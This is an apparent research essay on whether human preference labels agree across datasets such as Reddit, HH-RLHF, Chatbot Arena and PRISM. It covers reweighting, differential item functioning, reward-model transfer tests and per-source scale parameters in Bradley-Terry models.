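Effect sizes are harder to compare across datasets than signs. For Reddit, Movva and colleagues kept only pairs in which the winner had at least 10 upvotes and twice as many as the loser. For PRISM, they compared the best of four responses with the worst. Both choices make the labels more decisive, which inflates the coefficients. Ratios between coefficients in the same dataset are safer to compare, because inflation that affects both coefficients equally cancels out.

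These preferences affect what reward models learn. Movva and colleagues trained a reward model on Arena and tested it on the safety questions of RewardBench 2, a benchmark where random guessing scores 25%. The model scored 8.9%, so it usually preferred an unsafe response. They then flipped the labels of the 1,000 pairs in which the refusal feature was strongest. The retrained model scored 46.2%, with no significant loss on the benchmark's other categories. The same edit moved 16 of 30 models on the Arena leaderboard by at least 50 rating points.

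The relabeling result doesn't depend on why Arena's visitors voted as they did, because a reward model can learn to prefer a feature that merely correlates with people's choices. But why they voted that way matters a great deal when testing invariance.

### Why a reversed sign may not be a disagreement

Different prompts can reverse a coefficient even if all labelers have the same tastes. In *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings*, Vodrahalli, Wei and Zou (2025) had GPT-4o infer the likely reason for each of 18,319 votes in Chatbot Arena. Humor was rarely a reason in computer science and AI, but it was one of the most distinctive reasons in arts and humanities. The reasons are GPT-4o's guesses rather than the voters' own accounts, but the pattern is plausible. If it holds, a dataset with more programming questions would reward jokes less, even with the same voters.

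Differences in topic could explain part of the contrast between PRISM and Arena, because PRISM's organizers encouraged annotators to discuss contentious topics such as abortion and religion, where a joke is more likely to go wrong. Still, this comparison is more informative than the one between Reddit and HH-RLHF, because in both PRISM and Arena, language models wrote the responses and the person who wrote the prompt judged them. An easy next step would be to compare Arena's votes on similar topics with PRISM's.

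How a dataset's responses were generated can also make a coefficient misleading. In Community Alignment, answers that stress sustainability lose 34 points, even though 75% of the annotators describe themselves as centrist or left-leaning. Movva and colleagues found that sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request in these pairs. For example, one user asked for stylish outfits for a formal event, and the losing answer said that sustainability should come first. The model had been instructed to write answers with diverse values, so it brought up sustainability even when the user hadn't asked about it. The coefficient therefore mostly measures a dislike of irrelevant answers, and it could well be positive in a dataset where sustainability is relevant, such as one about home insulation.

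The regressions also include only one feature at a time besides length, which can make identical tastes look different. Suppose labelers of a Reddit dataset and a chatbot dataset both give informality a weight of −0.2 and personal anecdotes a weight of +1. If informal responses on Reddit also tend to have more anecdotes, by 0.5 units for each unit of informality, a regression that leaves out anecdotes gives informality a weight of roughly −0.2 + 0.5 = +0.3. If the two features are unrelated among chatbot answers, the same regression gives −0.2 there. Including all the common features in one regression fixes this for those features, but not for any left out.

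Differences in who wrote the responses are harder to deal with. People wrote the Reddit answers and language models wrote the HH-RLHF ones, so "informal" may describe an experienced cook's offhand tip in one dataset and a chatbot's forced cheerfulness in the other. *Robust Predictive Modeling Under Unseen Data Distribution Shifts* (Duan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example from a US online retailer. Before a big promotion, customers who got larger discounts by email were more likely to stop buying, but afterward they were less likely to.

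Duan and colleagues classify the reversal as concept shift, and they may be right. But the retailer's earlier discounts never exceeded 20%, the new offer was "buy one, get two free", and the customers from the two periods barely overlap in their recorded features. If modest discounts attract people who soon leave and very large ones keep customers, the effect would change sign even if the relationship between discount size and retention stayed the same.

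Refusals are probably the strongest case for a real disagreement. Arena's voters mark them down, while HH-RLHF's labelers mark down responses that engage with violent or illegal requests. Movva and colleagues checked the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and found that the refusals were mostly appropriate, so chatbots refusing harmless questions doesn't fully explain the votes. HH-RLHF's red-teaming workers also answered a separate question, which is another reason to expect different labels.

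But even here the prompts differ. The Arena examples printed in the study request explicit or grotesque fiction, whereas many HH-RLHF prompts ask for help with violence or crime. Someone could consistently want a chatbot to write the fiction and refuse to help with the crime. HH-RLHF also penalizes uncertainty and deflection by 14 points, so a coefficient for "refusals" in general would depend on how many of its prompts are harmful. The comparison should at least separate the helpfulness pairs from the harmlessness pairs.

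### Matching, reweighting and decomposing the difference

To separate differences in preference from differences in the text being compared, we can compare similar pairs, most simply by matching. For each Reddit pair, we look for a pair in the other dataset with the same topic, a similar difference in length and similar values of the other features. We then compare how often the more informal response wins in each dataset's matched pairs.

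Reweighting serves the same purpose and discards fewer pairs. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) uses it to explain why a model's accuracy drops on new data. The method also works for win rates, because the informal response's win rate is the accuracy of the rule "pick the informal response".

Let P be Reddit, Q the other dataset, and R(x) the informal response's win rate among pairs with characteristics x. Cai and colleagues define a shared distribution S, which gives the most weight to characteristics that are common in both datasets. The total difference then has three parts:

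$$\underbrace{E_S[R_P]-E_P[R_P]}_{\text{text: Reddit to shared}}+\underbrace{E_S[R_Q-R_P]}_{\text{labels}}+\underbrace{E_Q[R_Q]-E_S[R_Q]}_{\text{text: shared to other}}$$

The middle term compares the two groups of labelers on the same mixture of pairs, so it measures concept shift. The outer terms measure covariate shift. To estimate them, we train a classifier to predict which dataset a pair comes from. With samples of equal size, each pair is weighted by the predicted probability that it comes from the other dataset, so pairs that are hard to classify count the most.

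The made-up example below has two kinds of prompt, light and serious. Light prompts make up 80% of the Reddit data and 20% of the chatbot data. The informal response wins 60% of comparisons in the Reddit data and 45% in the chatbot data, both when the labelers share the same tastes and when they don't.

| Informal response's win rate | Same tastes: Reddit | Same tastes: chatbot | Different tastes: Reddit | Different tastes: chatbot |
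|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light prompts | 65% | 65% | 60% | 45% |
| Serious prompts | 40% | 40% | 60% | 45% |
| All prompts | 60% | 45% | 60% | 45% |
| After reweighting | 52.5% | 52.5% | 60% | 45% |

Light Reddit pairs get a weight of 0.2 and serious ones 0.8, so the two kinds of prompt count equally. The chatbot weights are reversed. If the labelers have the same tastes, reweighting removes the gap, and the three terms are −7.5, 0 and −7.5 points. If their tastes differ, the whole 15-point gap remains, all of it in the label term.

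The label term also includes the effect of anything that the characteristics leave out. In one experiment, Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia and applied it to Maryland, where its accuracy fell from 70% to 61%. The decomposition attributed 6.3 points of the drop to the label term, and 0.8 and 1.4 to the other two. But the researchers had deliberately withheld people's education, which affects employment and is higher in Maryland. With education included, the model's accuracy in Maryland was 70%. The equivalent mistake with preferences would be to match pairs on topic and length but not on the accuracy of the responses, and then to report a difference in that accuracy as a difference in taste.

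### When the datasets don't overlap

Adding more characteristics to fix this makes the datasets easier to tell apart. A classifier with access to the full text will recognize nearly every Reddit comment. Suppose it gives 9,900 of 10,000 Reddit pairs a weight of 0.001 and the other 100 a weight of 0.5. The weighted average is then about as precise as an unweighted average of 143 pairs. Those 100 pairs may also be atypical, such as Reddit comments that read like customer service.

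If no pairs in one dataset share characteristics with pairs in the other, Cai and colleagues' decomposition isn't valid, because S contains nothing. Regression software will still return a coefficient for each dataset, and the difference between the coefficients will look as precise as any other. But that difference will depend entirely on the assumption that the fitted curve continues in the same way outside the data.

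When two datasets overlap only partly, conclusions about their labels apply only to the overlap. When Cai and colleagues trained an employment model only on people aged 25 or under and tested it on everyone, the label term was about zero and a lack of similar training examples accounted for 17.2 points. The near-zero label term applies only to the young people in both samples. Likewise, agreement between Reddit voters and paid workers on recipes is weak evidence that they would agree on requests for dangerous advice.

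Training a representation to hide which dataset a pair came from doesn't solve the problem either. Cai and colleagues tested this method, called domain-adversarial training, on satellite images from different years. Compared with ordinary training, it reduced the two terms for differences in the images, which correspond to the text terms here, from 2.8 and 4.6 points to 0.3 and 1.5. But the label term rose from about zero to 5.3 points, and the model was no more accurate on the new images. The features had become more similar across datasets, but their relationship to the labels differed more. Wu and Choudhury's domain-invariant reward model relies on a similar idea, so it would be worth running this decomposition on it.

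Humans wrote every response in the Reddit dataset, and a language model wrote nearly every response in HH-RLHF. Leaving authorship out of the characteristics could make its effects look like differences in taste, but including it removes the overlap between the datasets. Reweighting therefore can't separate the two, and doing so would require new labels on the existing pairs or Reddit-style votes on chatbot answers. Arena, PRISM and Community Alignment are much better candidates for the indirect test.

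### Measurement invariance and differential item functioning

Psychologists and test designers have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Suppose a math test has a question about cricket scores. British students might do better on it than American students who are equally good at math, because they know the rules of cricket. A difference in scores on that question would then reflect knowledge of cricket as well as math ability.

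Measurement invariance is the requirement that this doesn't happen. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) quotes the standard definition, from Meredith (1993), which in slightly simplified notation is:

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

X is the observed answer, ξ is the hidden trait the test is meant to measure, g is the group, and F is the distribution of answers. Once we know the trait, the group should not change the distribution of answers. If X is a preference label, ξ the quality gap and g the label source, this condition is the quality-level version of the invariance assumption. Metric invariance, one of the weaker versions, requires only that answers respond equally strongly to the trait in every group, and lets baselines and noise differ.

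A question, or "item", shows differential item functioning when it fails this requirement. To detect it, researchers compare people from different groups who have the same level of the trait. They can't observe the trait directly, so they estimate it from anchor items, which are questions they assume work the same way in every group. The anchors put the groups on a common scale. Without them, researchers couldn't distinguish a question that is harder for one group from a group that is less able.

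Preference datasets without shared pairs have no ready-made anchors, and the choice of anchor affects the conclusion. Suppose correctness has a log-odds coefficient of 2 in one dataset and 1 in another, while length has a coefficient of 0.5 in both. If we anchor on correctness, we assume both groups of labelers value it equally, so we double the second dataset's coefficients, and its labelers then seem to value length more than the first group does. If we anchor on length, the scales already match, and the second group seems to value correctness less. The weight of correctness relative to length differs between the datasets either way, but the anchor determines which feature the two groups seem to value differently.

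Pairs with a known quality gap, such as checkable math answers, would make the best anchors. The prompts that Movva and colleagues removed because they had objectively correct answers might therefore be the most useful. Using these anchors still assumes that different groups care equally about small errors, which may not be true.

Apparently, nobody has yet run a differential item functioning analysis across public preference datasets. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to proposing one. It recommends the analysis for detecting when annotators interpret the same criterion differently. For example, one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Repeated labels can't reveal this problem, because an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will give the same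 answers when asked again. The paper's experiments measure consistency instead of testing for these differences in interpretation.

They also explain that training personalized models may make sense if annotators have different values, but that a clearer question is the better remedy if annotators understood the question differently.

Related work applies these tools to language models as raters. *Rating the Raters* (2026) tested nine models on a ten-item questionnaire about hate speech and found a significant mismatch with the expected severity in 30 of the 90 model-item combinations. *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) leaves differential item functioning for length, position and self-preference to future work. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes a Bradley-Terry model with terms for position and for each judge's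 affinity to particular models, so that the ranking doesn't depend on which judge is used.

Maia Polo and colleagues analyzed six model judges using what amounts to a differential item functioning test, although they don't call it that. Their analysis requires people and judges to label the same pairs.

### Biases that all the label sources share

All of these tests look for differences, so they can't detect a bias that every label source has. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate a hidden preference for each item from the answers of a panel of model judges. It describes this as a preference that the panel shares, and uses separate truth labels to check whether it is right. If every judge on the panel favors long answers, the estimated preference will include that bias.

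Length is the most likely bias of this kind. Vodrahalli and colleagues analyzed Arena votes and found that thoroughness was a likely reason for 39% of choices and concision for 15%. Maia Polo and colleagues found that six model judges gave length less weight than people did, both in Arena and on a second benchmark, BigGen Bench. Unless this result is an artifact of the method, people may be a larger source of length bias than models, though developers often blame the models.

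The evidence doesn't show that the preference for longer answers is universal, let alone equally strong everywhere. Movva and colleagues control for length in all seven datasets instead of comparing its effects across them, and Wedgwood and colleagues found that Reddit users preferred shorter answers than GPT-5.1 did. Fitting the length coefficient separately for each dataset would be easy and worth doing before using an invariance method.

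Agreement between label sources is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the sources aren't independent. Developers train models such as GPT-4 on human preferences and then use those models to label new datasets. Maia Polo and colleagues found that their six judges had similar biases, and they suggest similar training as the reason. A model's labels can therefore reward a feature that people reward for a bad reason.

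Whether a taste shared by people and judges counts as a bias depends on the goal. Maia Polo and colleagues argue that removing a feature both value could make a judge less accurate at predicting human preferences. They are right, but a developer who wants to reward quality may have good reason to remove it anyway. The stability of a coefficient doesn't help to choose between these goals. In the earlier numerical example, length was invariant across all three sources, and exact IRM kept it and discarded quality.

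The real datasets could lead to a similar result. Structured formatting has a fairly consistent positive effect, while the effect of refusing harmful requests changes sign between Arena and HH-RLHF. A method that keeps only stable features would tend to reward structured formatting and ignore whether an answer refuses a harmful request. Movva and colleagues got their safety improvement by deciding that Arena's voters were wrong about those 1,000 pairs, a judgment they could not have made by comparing coefficients.

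An experiment can help show whether labelers reward length itself. A researcher can pad an answer with repetition, without adding information, and have labelers compare the two versions. If they choose the longer one, they are rewarding length itself. Otherwise, the length coefficient in the original data probably reflects the extra information that longer answers usually contain.

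## Reading the results of training on one dataset and testing on another

Researchers often train a reward model on one preference dataset and measure how often it picks the preferred response in another. These transfer tests need no new labels, and the datasets don't have to share any response pairs. However, the two groups of labelers can want different things even when accuracy is high, or the same things when it is low.

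### How a perfect ranking can score 65%

Suppose the labelers of two datasets agree on which response is better in every pair, but they pick it 85% of the time in the clean dataset and 65% of the time in the noisy one. A reward model that always ranks the better response higher will score 85% on the clean dataset and 65% on the noisy one. It will seem to lose 20 points in transfer if it was trained on the clean dataset, and to gain 20 if it was trained on the noisy one, even though it orders the responses the same way in both cases.

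Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the score gaps. The model trained on the clean dataset gives the better response a probability of 0.85. It orders every pair in the noisy dataset correctly, but its log loss there is 0.77, worse than the 0.69 from guessing 50% for every pair. High transfer accuracy is therefore no evidence that label probabilities are the same across datasets, as the invariance assumption requires.

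A score of 65% could also be a real failure. On the clean dataset, a model that gets the order right in only 71% of pairs scores 65% too (0.71 × 0.85 + 0.29 × 0.15). To tell the two cases apart, we need the accuracy of a model trained on the target dataset itself, often called the ceiling. A useful summary is the share of above-chance accuracy that survives the transfer:

$$k = \frac{\text{transfer accuracy} - 50\%}{\text{ceiling} - 50\%}$$

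k is 1 for the perfect ranker on noisy labels and 0.43 for the model that misorders 29% of the clean pairs. This correction is only approximate for real data, because it assumes that labelers are equally consistent on every pair and that the target-trained model orders all pairs correctly.

### The case for a common core

The best evidence that labelers share preferences comes from a study of internet forums. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *WorldPM*, collected questions and replies from StackExchange, Reddit and Quora, and paired replies with different vote totals. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 800,000 pairs from each forum, then tested the models on benchmarks that mostly contain chatbot answers. The accuracies, in percent, were:

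| Tested on | Trained on Reddit | Trained on Quora | Trained on StackExchange | Trained on StackExchange's math site only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena votes | 55.1 | 60.2 | 62.8 | 62.9 |
| Correct vs. incorrect answers | 59.4 | 57.7 | 62.1 | 62.0 |
| RMB (mainly GPT-4 labels) | 59.5 | 66.1 | 76.7 | 75.0 |
| RewardBench | 77.0 | 69.0 | 84.4 | 83.3 |
| RM-Bench | 60.7 | 60.9 | 72.5 | 75.0 |

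The most surprising result is in the last column, where a model trained only on mathematics questions predicted Arena votes as well as one trained on all of StackExchange. Wang and colleagues conclude that general human preferences can transfer across domains. They also trained separate models on StackExchange, Reddit, Quora and HelpSteer2, a dataset labeled by trained annotators, and tested each model on the other datasets. Among the models trained on forum data, the StackExchange model generalized best.

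Training on StackExchange votes gave 62.8% accuracy on Arena votes, close to what models of the same size trained on chatbot answers achieved in the same paper: 62.1% with HelpSteer2, 60.9% with UltraFeedback, and 65.5% with a collection of about 800,000 preference pairs. If we take 65.5% as a rough ceiling, StackExchange votes have a k of 0.83. That is high for votes on answers that people wrote for each other, and it is hard to explain unless the voters and Arena's visitors have a good deal in common.

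The same calculation gives Reddit a k of only 0.33. All three forums use votes, so the type of label doesn't explain the difference. SHP comes from Reddit, so for anyone planning to use it, the much less encouraging Reddit column is more relevant than the StackExchange one.

Reward models seem to carry over mostly a preference for correct and relevant answers from one dataset to another. Wang and colleagues then trained models of up to 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs. With more data, the models kept getting better at spotting answers that were well written but wrong or off topic. The largest model also kept improving on math, code and factual questions. But on Arena votes, HelpSteer2 and GPT-4's helpfulness labels, the test loss soon leveled off or rose.

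Wang and colleagues think style is one reason. Their models relied less on length and formatting as training went on, while Arena's visitors and GPT-4 still favored both. Confidence could be another, because larger score gaps raise the log loss on noisy labels even if the ordering stays the same. These can't be the whole explanation, because more training data still didn't help when Wang and colleagues refitted the scale of the scores on each test set and controlled for style. They leave the reason open.

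The StackExchange model was also a good starting point for further training. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned it on HelpSteer2, it predicted 63.8% of Arena votes, compared with 62.1% without the StackExchange training. This suggests that the datasets share useful features, but it doesn't show that their labelers weight those features equally, because fine-tuning can change how much weight the model gives each one.

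One of their experiments supports a common core less strongly than it appears to. They used an existing reward model to remove Quora pairs where its ranking differed from the votes, and the Quora-trained model's accuracy on RewardBench rose from 69.0% to 85.4%. Filtering with any reward model selects labels that match that model's preferences, which may account for much of the improvement.

Wang and colleagues also trained models on forum pairs that the filter had rejected, and these models scored only 16–20% on RewardBench. The team sees the rejected labels as genuine human preferences that only appear to contradict the rest. They may be, but this result isn't evidence for it. Every rejected label is the opposite of the existing reward model's judgment, so training on even random votes filtered this way would produce a model that reverses those judgments.

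### Weak-to-strong training under preference shift

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* is more pessimistic about transfer. It studies weak-to-strong training, in which a small model learns from a dataset's original labels and then labels new pairs to train a larger model. This setup imitates people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The small and large models have 1 billion and 8 billion parameters in the Llama version, and 1.7 billion and 8 billion in the Qwen version.

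The experiments use three helpfulness datasets (the helpfulness half of HH-RLHF, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback) and three harmlessness datasets (the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL). Each model is trained on one dataset and tested on all three in its category. According to the paper, strong students can score well on the dataset they were trained on but fail to transfer to others. For example, the Llama student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3 but 54.4% on HH-RLHF.

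The full results support a weaker claim. The gains from ordinary weak-to-strong training did transfer to unseen datasets. The student beat its teacher on 22 of the 24 combinations of training dataset and unseen test dataset, and its average gain was 2.4 points on unseen datasets, compared with 1.2 points on the training dataset.

Accuracy on unseen datasets is low for almost all models. The student was on average 6.4 points less accurate than a large model trained on the test dataset's own labels. A large model trained on the other dataset's original labels was also 5.2 points less accurate than that model. Weak supervision therefore accounts for only about 1.2 points of the gap, and moving between datasets accounts for the rest.

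The large models trained on original labels are more useful for judging invariance, because the small teacher plays no part in them. These are the accuracies of the Llama models on the helpfulness datasets, in percent:

| Trained on | HelpSteer3 | HH-RLHF (helpful) | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 | 61.0 | 73.5 |
| HH-RLHF (helpful) | 67.8 | 72.6 | 71.5 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 | 64.7 | 77.3 |
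| No training: pick the longer response | 56 | 59 | 56 |

The last row is calculated from the share of pairs in which the preferred response is longer. The model trained on HelpSteer3 transfers well to UltraFeedback (k = 0.86) but poorly to HH-RLHF (k = 0.49), where it beats the length rule by only 2 points. The corresponding Qwen model scored 58.4% on HH-RLHF, slightly below the length rule. These models may well have learned more than length, but their accuracy on HH-RLHF is little evidence that what they learned applies there.

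Harmlessness transferred much better than helpfulness. The average gap to a target-trained model was 2.0 points for harmlessness and 8.4 for helpfulness. Some harmlessness gaps were negative. The Llama model trained on RAIL scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, while the one trained on PKU-SafeRLHF scored 89.3%, and the Qwen models showed the same pattern. RAIL has fewer training pairs, so the amount of data doesn't explain this. A target-trained model's accuracy is therefore a reference point that other models can exceed.

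According to the paper, transfer is poor because fine-tuning moves the large model's internal representations toward features specific to the training dataset. The paper's proposed remedy, ANCHOR, penalizes moving too far from the original pretrained model's representations. ANCHOR reduced the student's average gap on unseen datasets from 6.37 to 5.45 points, so most of the gap remained.

Changes in representation probably play some part. When the researchers froze the representations of Llama students trained on HelpSteer3 and fitted a linear classifier to them, the classifier's accuracy on HH-RLHF was 60.0% with ANCHOR and 55.1% without it. But the Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 did worse on HH-RLHF than its small teacher at every anchoring strength and choice of layer tested. The paper suggests a mismatch in preferences as a possible reason. That would be concept shift, and preserving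 a model's representations can't resolve a disagreement between labelers.

### Why both directions matter

Results from 2024 show how misleading a single direction can be. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared ordinary reward models with the implicit ones that DPO produces. Their ordinary 2-billion-parameter models had these accuracies, in percent:

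| Trained on | UltraFeedback | Arena | HH-RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 77.7 | 74.4 | 58.0 |
| Arena | 66.2 | 74.1 | 54.2 |
| HH-RLHF | 63.9 | 67.4 | 70.4 |

The model trained on UltraFeedback predicted Arena votes as well as the model trained on Arena votes did, but k is only 0.59 from Arena to UltraFeedback. The first result alone therefore doesn't show that GPT-4's labels and the visitors' votes are interchangeable. The gap between the two directions is larger for Arena and HH-RLHF, with a k of 0.72 from HH-RLHF to Arena and 0.20 from Arena to HH-RLHF.

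Jokes show the same effect. In *lmfaoooo at SemEval-2026 Task 1* (2026), a paper on humor preferences, a model trained on Reddit data was 52% accurate on a ScaleAI dataset, close to guessing. A model trained on the ScaleAI data was 72% accurate on Reddit, compared with 64% on its own test set. Reddit's labels seem easier to predict, since the model trained on them was 83% accurate on Reddit. But even after correcting for the ceilings, k is much lower from Reddit to ScaleAI (0.14) than from ScaleAI to Reddit (0.67).

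Transfer can be lopsided even when the preferences behind two datasets are the same. A model trained on many kinds of responses can learn features that are useful on a narrower dataset, while a model trained on the narrower one learns little about the other kinds. Some of the weakness of Arena-trained models may also come from having less data, since Lin and colleagues list 22,000 pairs for Arena and 115,000 for HH-RLHF.

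Scores below 50% are more informative, because noisy test labels can pull accuracy toward 50% but not below it. The Arena-trained model scored 37.7% on RewardBench's safety questions, while the HH-RLHF-trained model scored 74.1%. Either Arena's labels conflict with RewardBench's about safety, or the Arena-trained model relies on some feature that happens to predict the wrong response on these questions. Movva and colleagues found that Arena's visitors mark down refusals, which makes a conflict more likely.

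### What can cause a drop, and what can hide one

A drop in accuracy can come from unfamiliar prompts and responses, noisier labels in the test dataset, or a different labeling mechanism. Noise in the training data seems to matter less. Wang and colleagues found that models trained on StackExchange pairs whose scores differed by only 1 or 2 votes predicted Arena votes about as well as models trained on pairs at least 11 votes apart (63.1% and 62.5%). On RewardBench, the models trained on close pairs did worse (79.9% against 85.2%). Training can average out random errors if there are enough pairs, but errors in the test labels lower even a good model's score.

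The training method can also cause a drop in accuracy on a second dataset. Lin and colleagues trained DPO's implicit reward model and an ordinary reward model on HH-RLHF, and the two were about equally accurate on that dataset, at 70.8% and 70.4%. On Arena, the DPO model scored 62.6% and the ordinary one 67.4%. Both models had the same training data and were tested against the same labels, so differences in labeling can't explain this gap of almost 5 points.

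Lin and colleagues also ran two tests that kept the labeling mechanism fixed. In one, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles that the same labelers had judged. In the other, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts, generated new responses with Llama 3, and had GPT-4 label them using the original procedure. In both tests, DPO's reward model did worse than the ordinary one.

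The design deserves wider use because it changes the text but not the kind of labeler, so a new kind of labeler can't be the cause of a drop in accuracy. If accuracy falls 4 points below the ceiling when only the text changes, and 12 points when the labelers change as well, the change in labelers is a plausible explanation for part of the 8-point difference. The comparison is only rough, since the text may also be less familiar in the second test.

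Good transfer is just as ambiguous, because the datasets may share a bias. In all three harmlessness datasets, the preferred response is usually the shorter one, so a model that had learned only to prefer shorter responses would be right on roughly 57% of HH-RLHF's harmlessness pairs, 62% of PKU-SafeRLHF's and 66% of RAIL's. The trained models did much better than this on PKU-SafeRLHF and RAIL, so length can't explain most of their success there.

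The forum models at first relied heavily on length. Early in training, they were 82% accurate on StackExchange pairs in which the preferred reply was longer, and 57% accurate when it was shorter. Accuracy then rose slowly on the pairs with shorter preferred replies and stayed about the same on the others. The trained models also reached around 90% on two tests that include well-written answers with mistakes, so they weren't succeeding just by preferring long answers. A transfer test run early in training could easily have been misleading.

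### What to report

Transfer results would be much easier to interpret if papers reported four things.

1. **The ceiling for each dataset.** Train the same model, with the same method and number of pairs, on the target dataset's own labels. Give the raw accuracies alongside k, because k becomes unstable when the ceiling is close to 50%.
2. **Both directions of transfer.** Use equal numbers of training pairs, so that a larger dataset doesn't look like a more general one.
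3. **Calibration on each dataset.** Report how often responses win when the model gives them, say, a 70–80% chance. Then find the one number that, when it multiplies all the score gaps, gives the lowest log loss on held-out target pairs. In the example at the start of this section, multiplying by 0.36 lowers the loss on the noisy dataset from 0.77 to 0.65, which is as low as it can go. If the loss stays well above that of a target-trained model, the problem is more than a change of scale.
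4. **A length-only baseline.** Fit a model that sees only the two lengths on the source dataset, and test it on the target. Also report the full model's accuracy separately for pairs in which the preferred response is longer and pairs in which it is shorter.

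## Narrowing the invariance requirement

If two groups of labelers assign different probabilities to the same pairs, exact invariance across their datasets is out of reach, but a weaker requirement may still hold. Which one depends on how the labels differ:

| How the label sources differ | What to require instead |
|---|---|
| Only in how decisive they are | The same ordering of responses, with a separate scale for each source |
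| In how they weight features | Constant label probabilities across prompts or response models, within one labeling mechanism |
| In how they weight features, though some sources resemble each other | Constant label probabilities within each group of similar sources |
| In how they react to one known, unwanted feature | A score that doesn't change with that feature |

### A common ordering with a scale for each source

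To allow for differences in decisiveness, we add one positive number γ per label source to the Bradley-Terry model:

$$\Pr(A \succ B \mid x, e) = \sigma\big(\gamma_e\,[r(x,A) - r(x,B)]\big)$$

All sources share the scores r, so they must agree on the order of the responses. Training then chooses r and the scales together to maximize the log-likelihood, where A is the chosen response in each pair and B the rejected one:

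$$\mathcal{L}(r,\gamma)=\sum_e\sum_{i\in e}\log\sigma\big(\gamma_e\,[r(x_i,A_i)-r(x_i,B_i)]\big)$$

*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) uses this model to rank language models from the verdicts of model judges. The paper proves that the data determine the scores and scales only up to a common factor. If we double every score and halve every scale, each product stays the same, and so does each probability. We therefore have to fix one scale, usually at 1.

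Suppose A wins 73% of the time in one source and 95% in another. The log-odds are about 1 and 3. Dividing them by scales of 1 and 3 gives a score gap of 1 in both sources. If equal amounts of data from each source were pooled, A would win 84% of the time, and the model would fit a gap of 1.67, which is wrong for both sources.

Testing the model takes at least two pairs, because some scale will always fit a single pair as long as both sources favor the same response. If the first source prefers A 60% of the time on the second pair, the second source should prefer it 77% of the time.

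Xu and colleagues assume that every judge can compare every pair of models. Preference datasets without shared pairs violate this assumption, and a large reward model can then account for a difference in scale by changing its scores instead of γ. If it recognizes Reddit text, for example, it can triple its scores there and leave γ at 1. The ranking within each prompt doesn't change, but RLHF would optimize more strongly on prompts that resemble the high-scale dataset. Having both sources label a shared set of pairs prevents this.

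In one panel of eight judges, Xu and colleagues estimated scales ranging from 0.046, for a judge whose verdicts were close to random, to 3.511. On Chatbot Arena data, adding scales raised the rank correlation with a human-based ranking from 0.970 to 0.996. They also point out that GPT-4 moved from third place to first, but its lead over the runner-up, 0.728 to 0.725, is well within the margin of error.

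Xu and colleagues note that a judge's scale measures how well the judge's verdicts follow the ranking the model has learned, not whether they are correct. A judge with unusual tastes will therefore get a low scale even if it is careful, and its labels will count for less. It is safer to compare the judges' feature weights first and add scales only if the ratios between those weights match.

There are other models of unreliable labelers. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (2019) gives each user a separate noise level, which amounts to the same idea. *Who can we trust?* (2026) includes a version that calibrates each judge's scale against human judgments. In *Efficient Bayesian Inference from Noisy Pairwise Comparisons* (2025), each rater follows the Bradley-Terry model with some probability and otherwise flips a coin. A rater who flips a coin 40% of the time prefers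 the better response at most 80% of the time, however much better it is, whereas a rater with a low scale approaches 100% as the difference in quality grows. Raters' choices on the easiest pairs can therefore show which model fits better.

### When one scale per source isn't enough

*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) shows that multiplying sharpness by the same factor for every pair is harmless, but sharpness that varies from pair to pair can reverse a ranking. Suppose A is the best of three responses, B is second and C is worst. C has a glaring error that B lacks, so B beats C 88% of the time. A's advantages are harder to notice, so it beats each of the others only 60% of the time. Most labelers prefer the better response in every pair, yet a Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives B a score of 1.11, A 0.98 and C 0.

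The model treats A's narrow wins as evidence of small differences in quality, although raters may have missed a large difference. More labels of the same kind can't show which is the case. Xing proves that comparison labels alone can't separate the reward from raters' attention and default tendencies.

How much this matters in practice is less clear. Xing analyzed 15,001 Arena votes on 32 language models and rejected the hypothesis that any single set of scores explains them. But the misfit was only about 0.003 bits per comparison, and part of that was sampling noise. These votes were averaged over many prompts, so larger problems with individual pairs could have canceled out. In a separate visual task with 25 participants, the most sensitive person's scale was six times the least sensitive person's. A dataset that assigns different pairs to different people could therefore have uneven sharpness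 even with a single label source.

Zhang and Chen (2025), in *Model-free Rank Aggregation in the Presence of Rater Heterogeneity*, drop the scale altogether. They assume only that there is one overall ranking that every rater follows more often than not. Reliability can differ between raters and between pairs. Their method picks the ranking that agrees with the most comparisons, and they prove that the share of wrongly ordered pairs approaches zero as the data grows. The method would rank A, B and C correctly. However, it only ranks a fixed list of items, so it can't directly replace a reward model, which scores new text. Finding the best ranking is also computationally hard for long lists.

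*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) applies the same idea to reward models, arguing that a model used to optimize responses only has to rank them correctly. A correct ranking is enough to pick the best of several finished answers. But RLHF maximizes an average score minus a penalty, so the sizes of the gaps between scores can affect which language model is best by that measure.

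### Environments within one labeling mechanism

If the sources weight features differently, no set of scales will reconcile them. We can still look for invariance within a single labeling mechanism by varying the prompts or the response models while keeping the judge and the question the same. UltraFeedback is a good candidate because GPT-4 rated all the responses. We can split its pairs by which of the six prompt datasets they came from, or by which two of the 17 models wrote the responses (up to 136 combinations).

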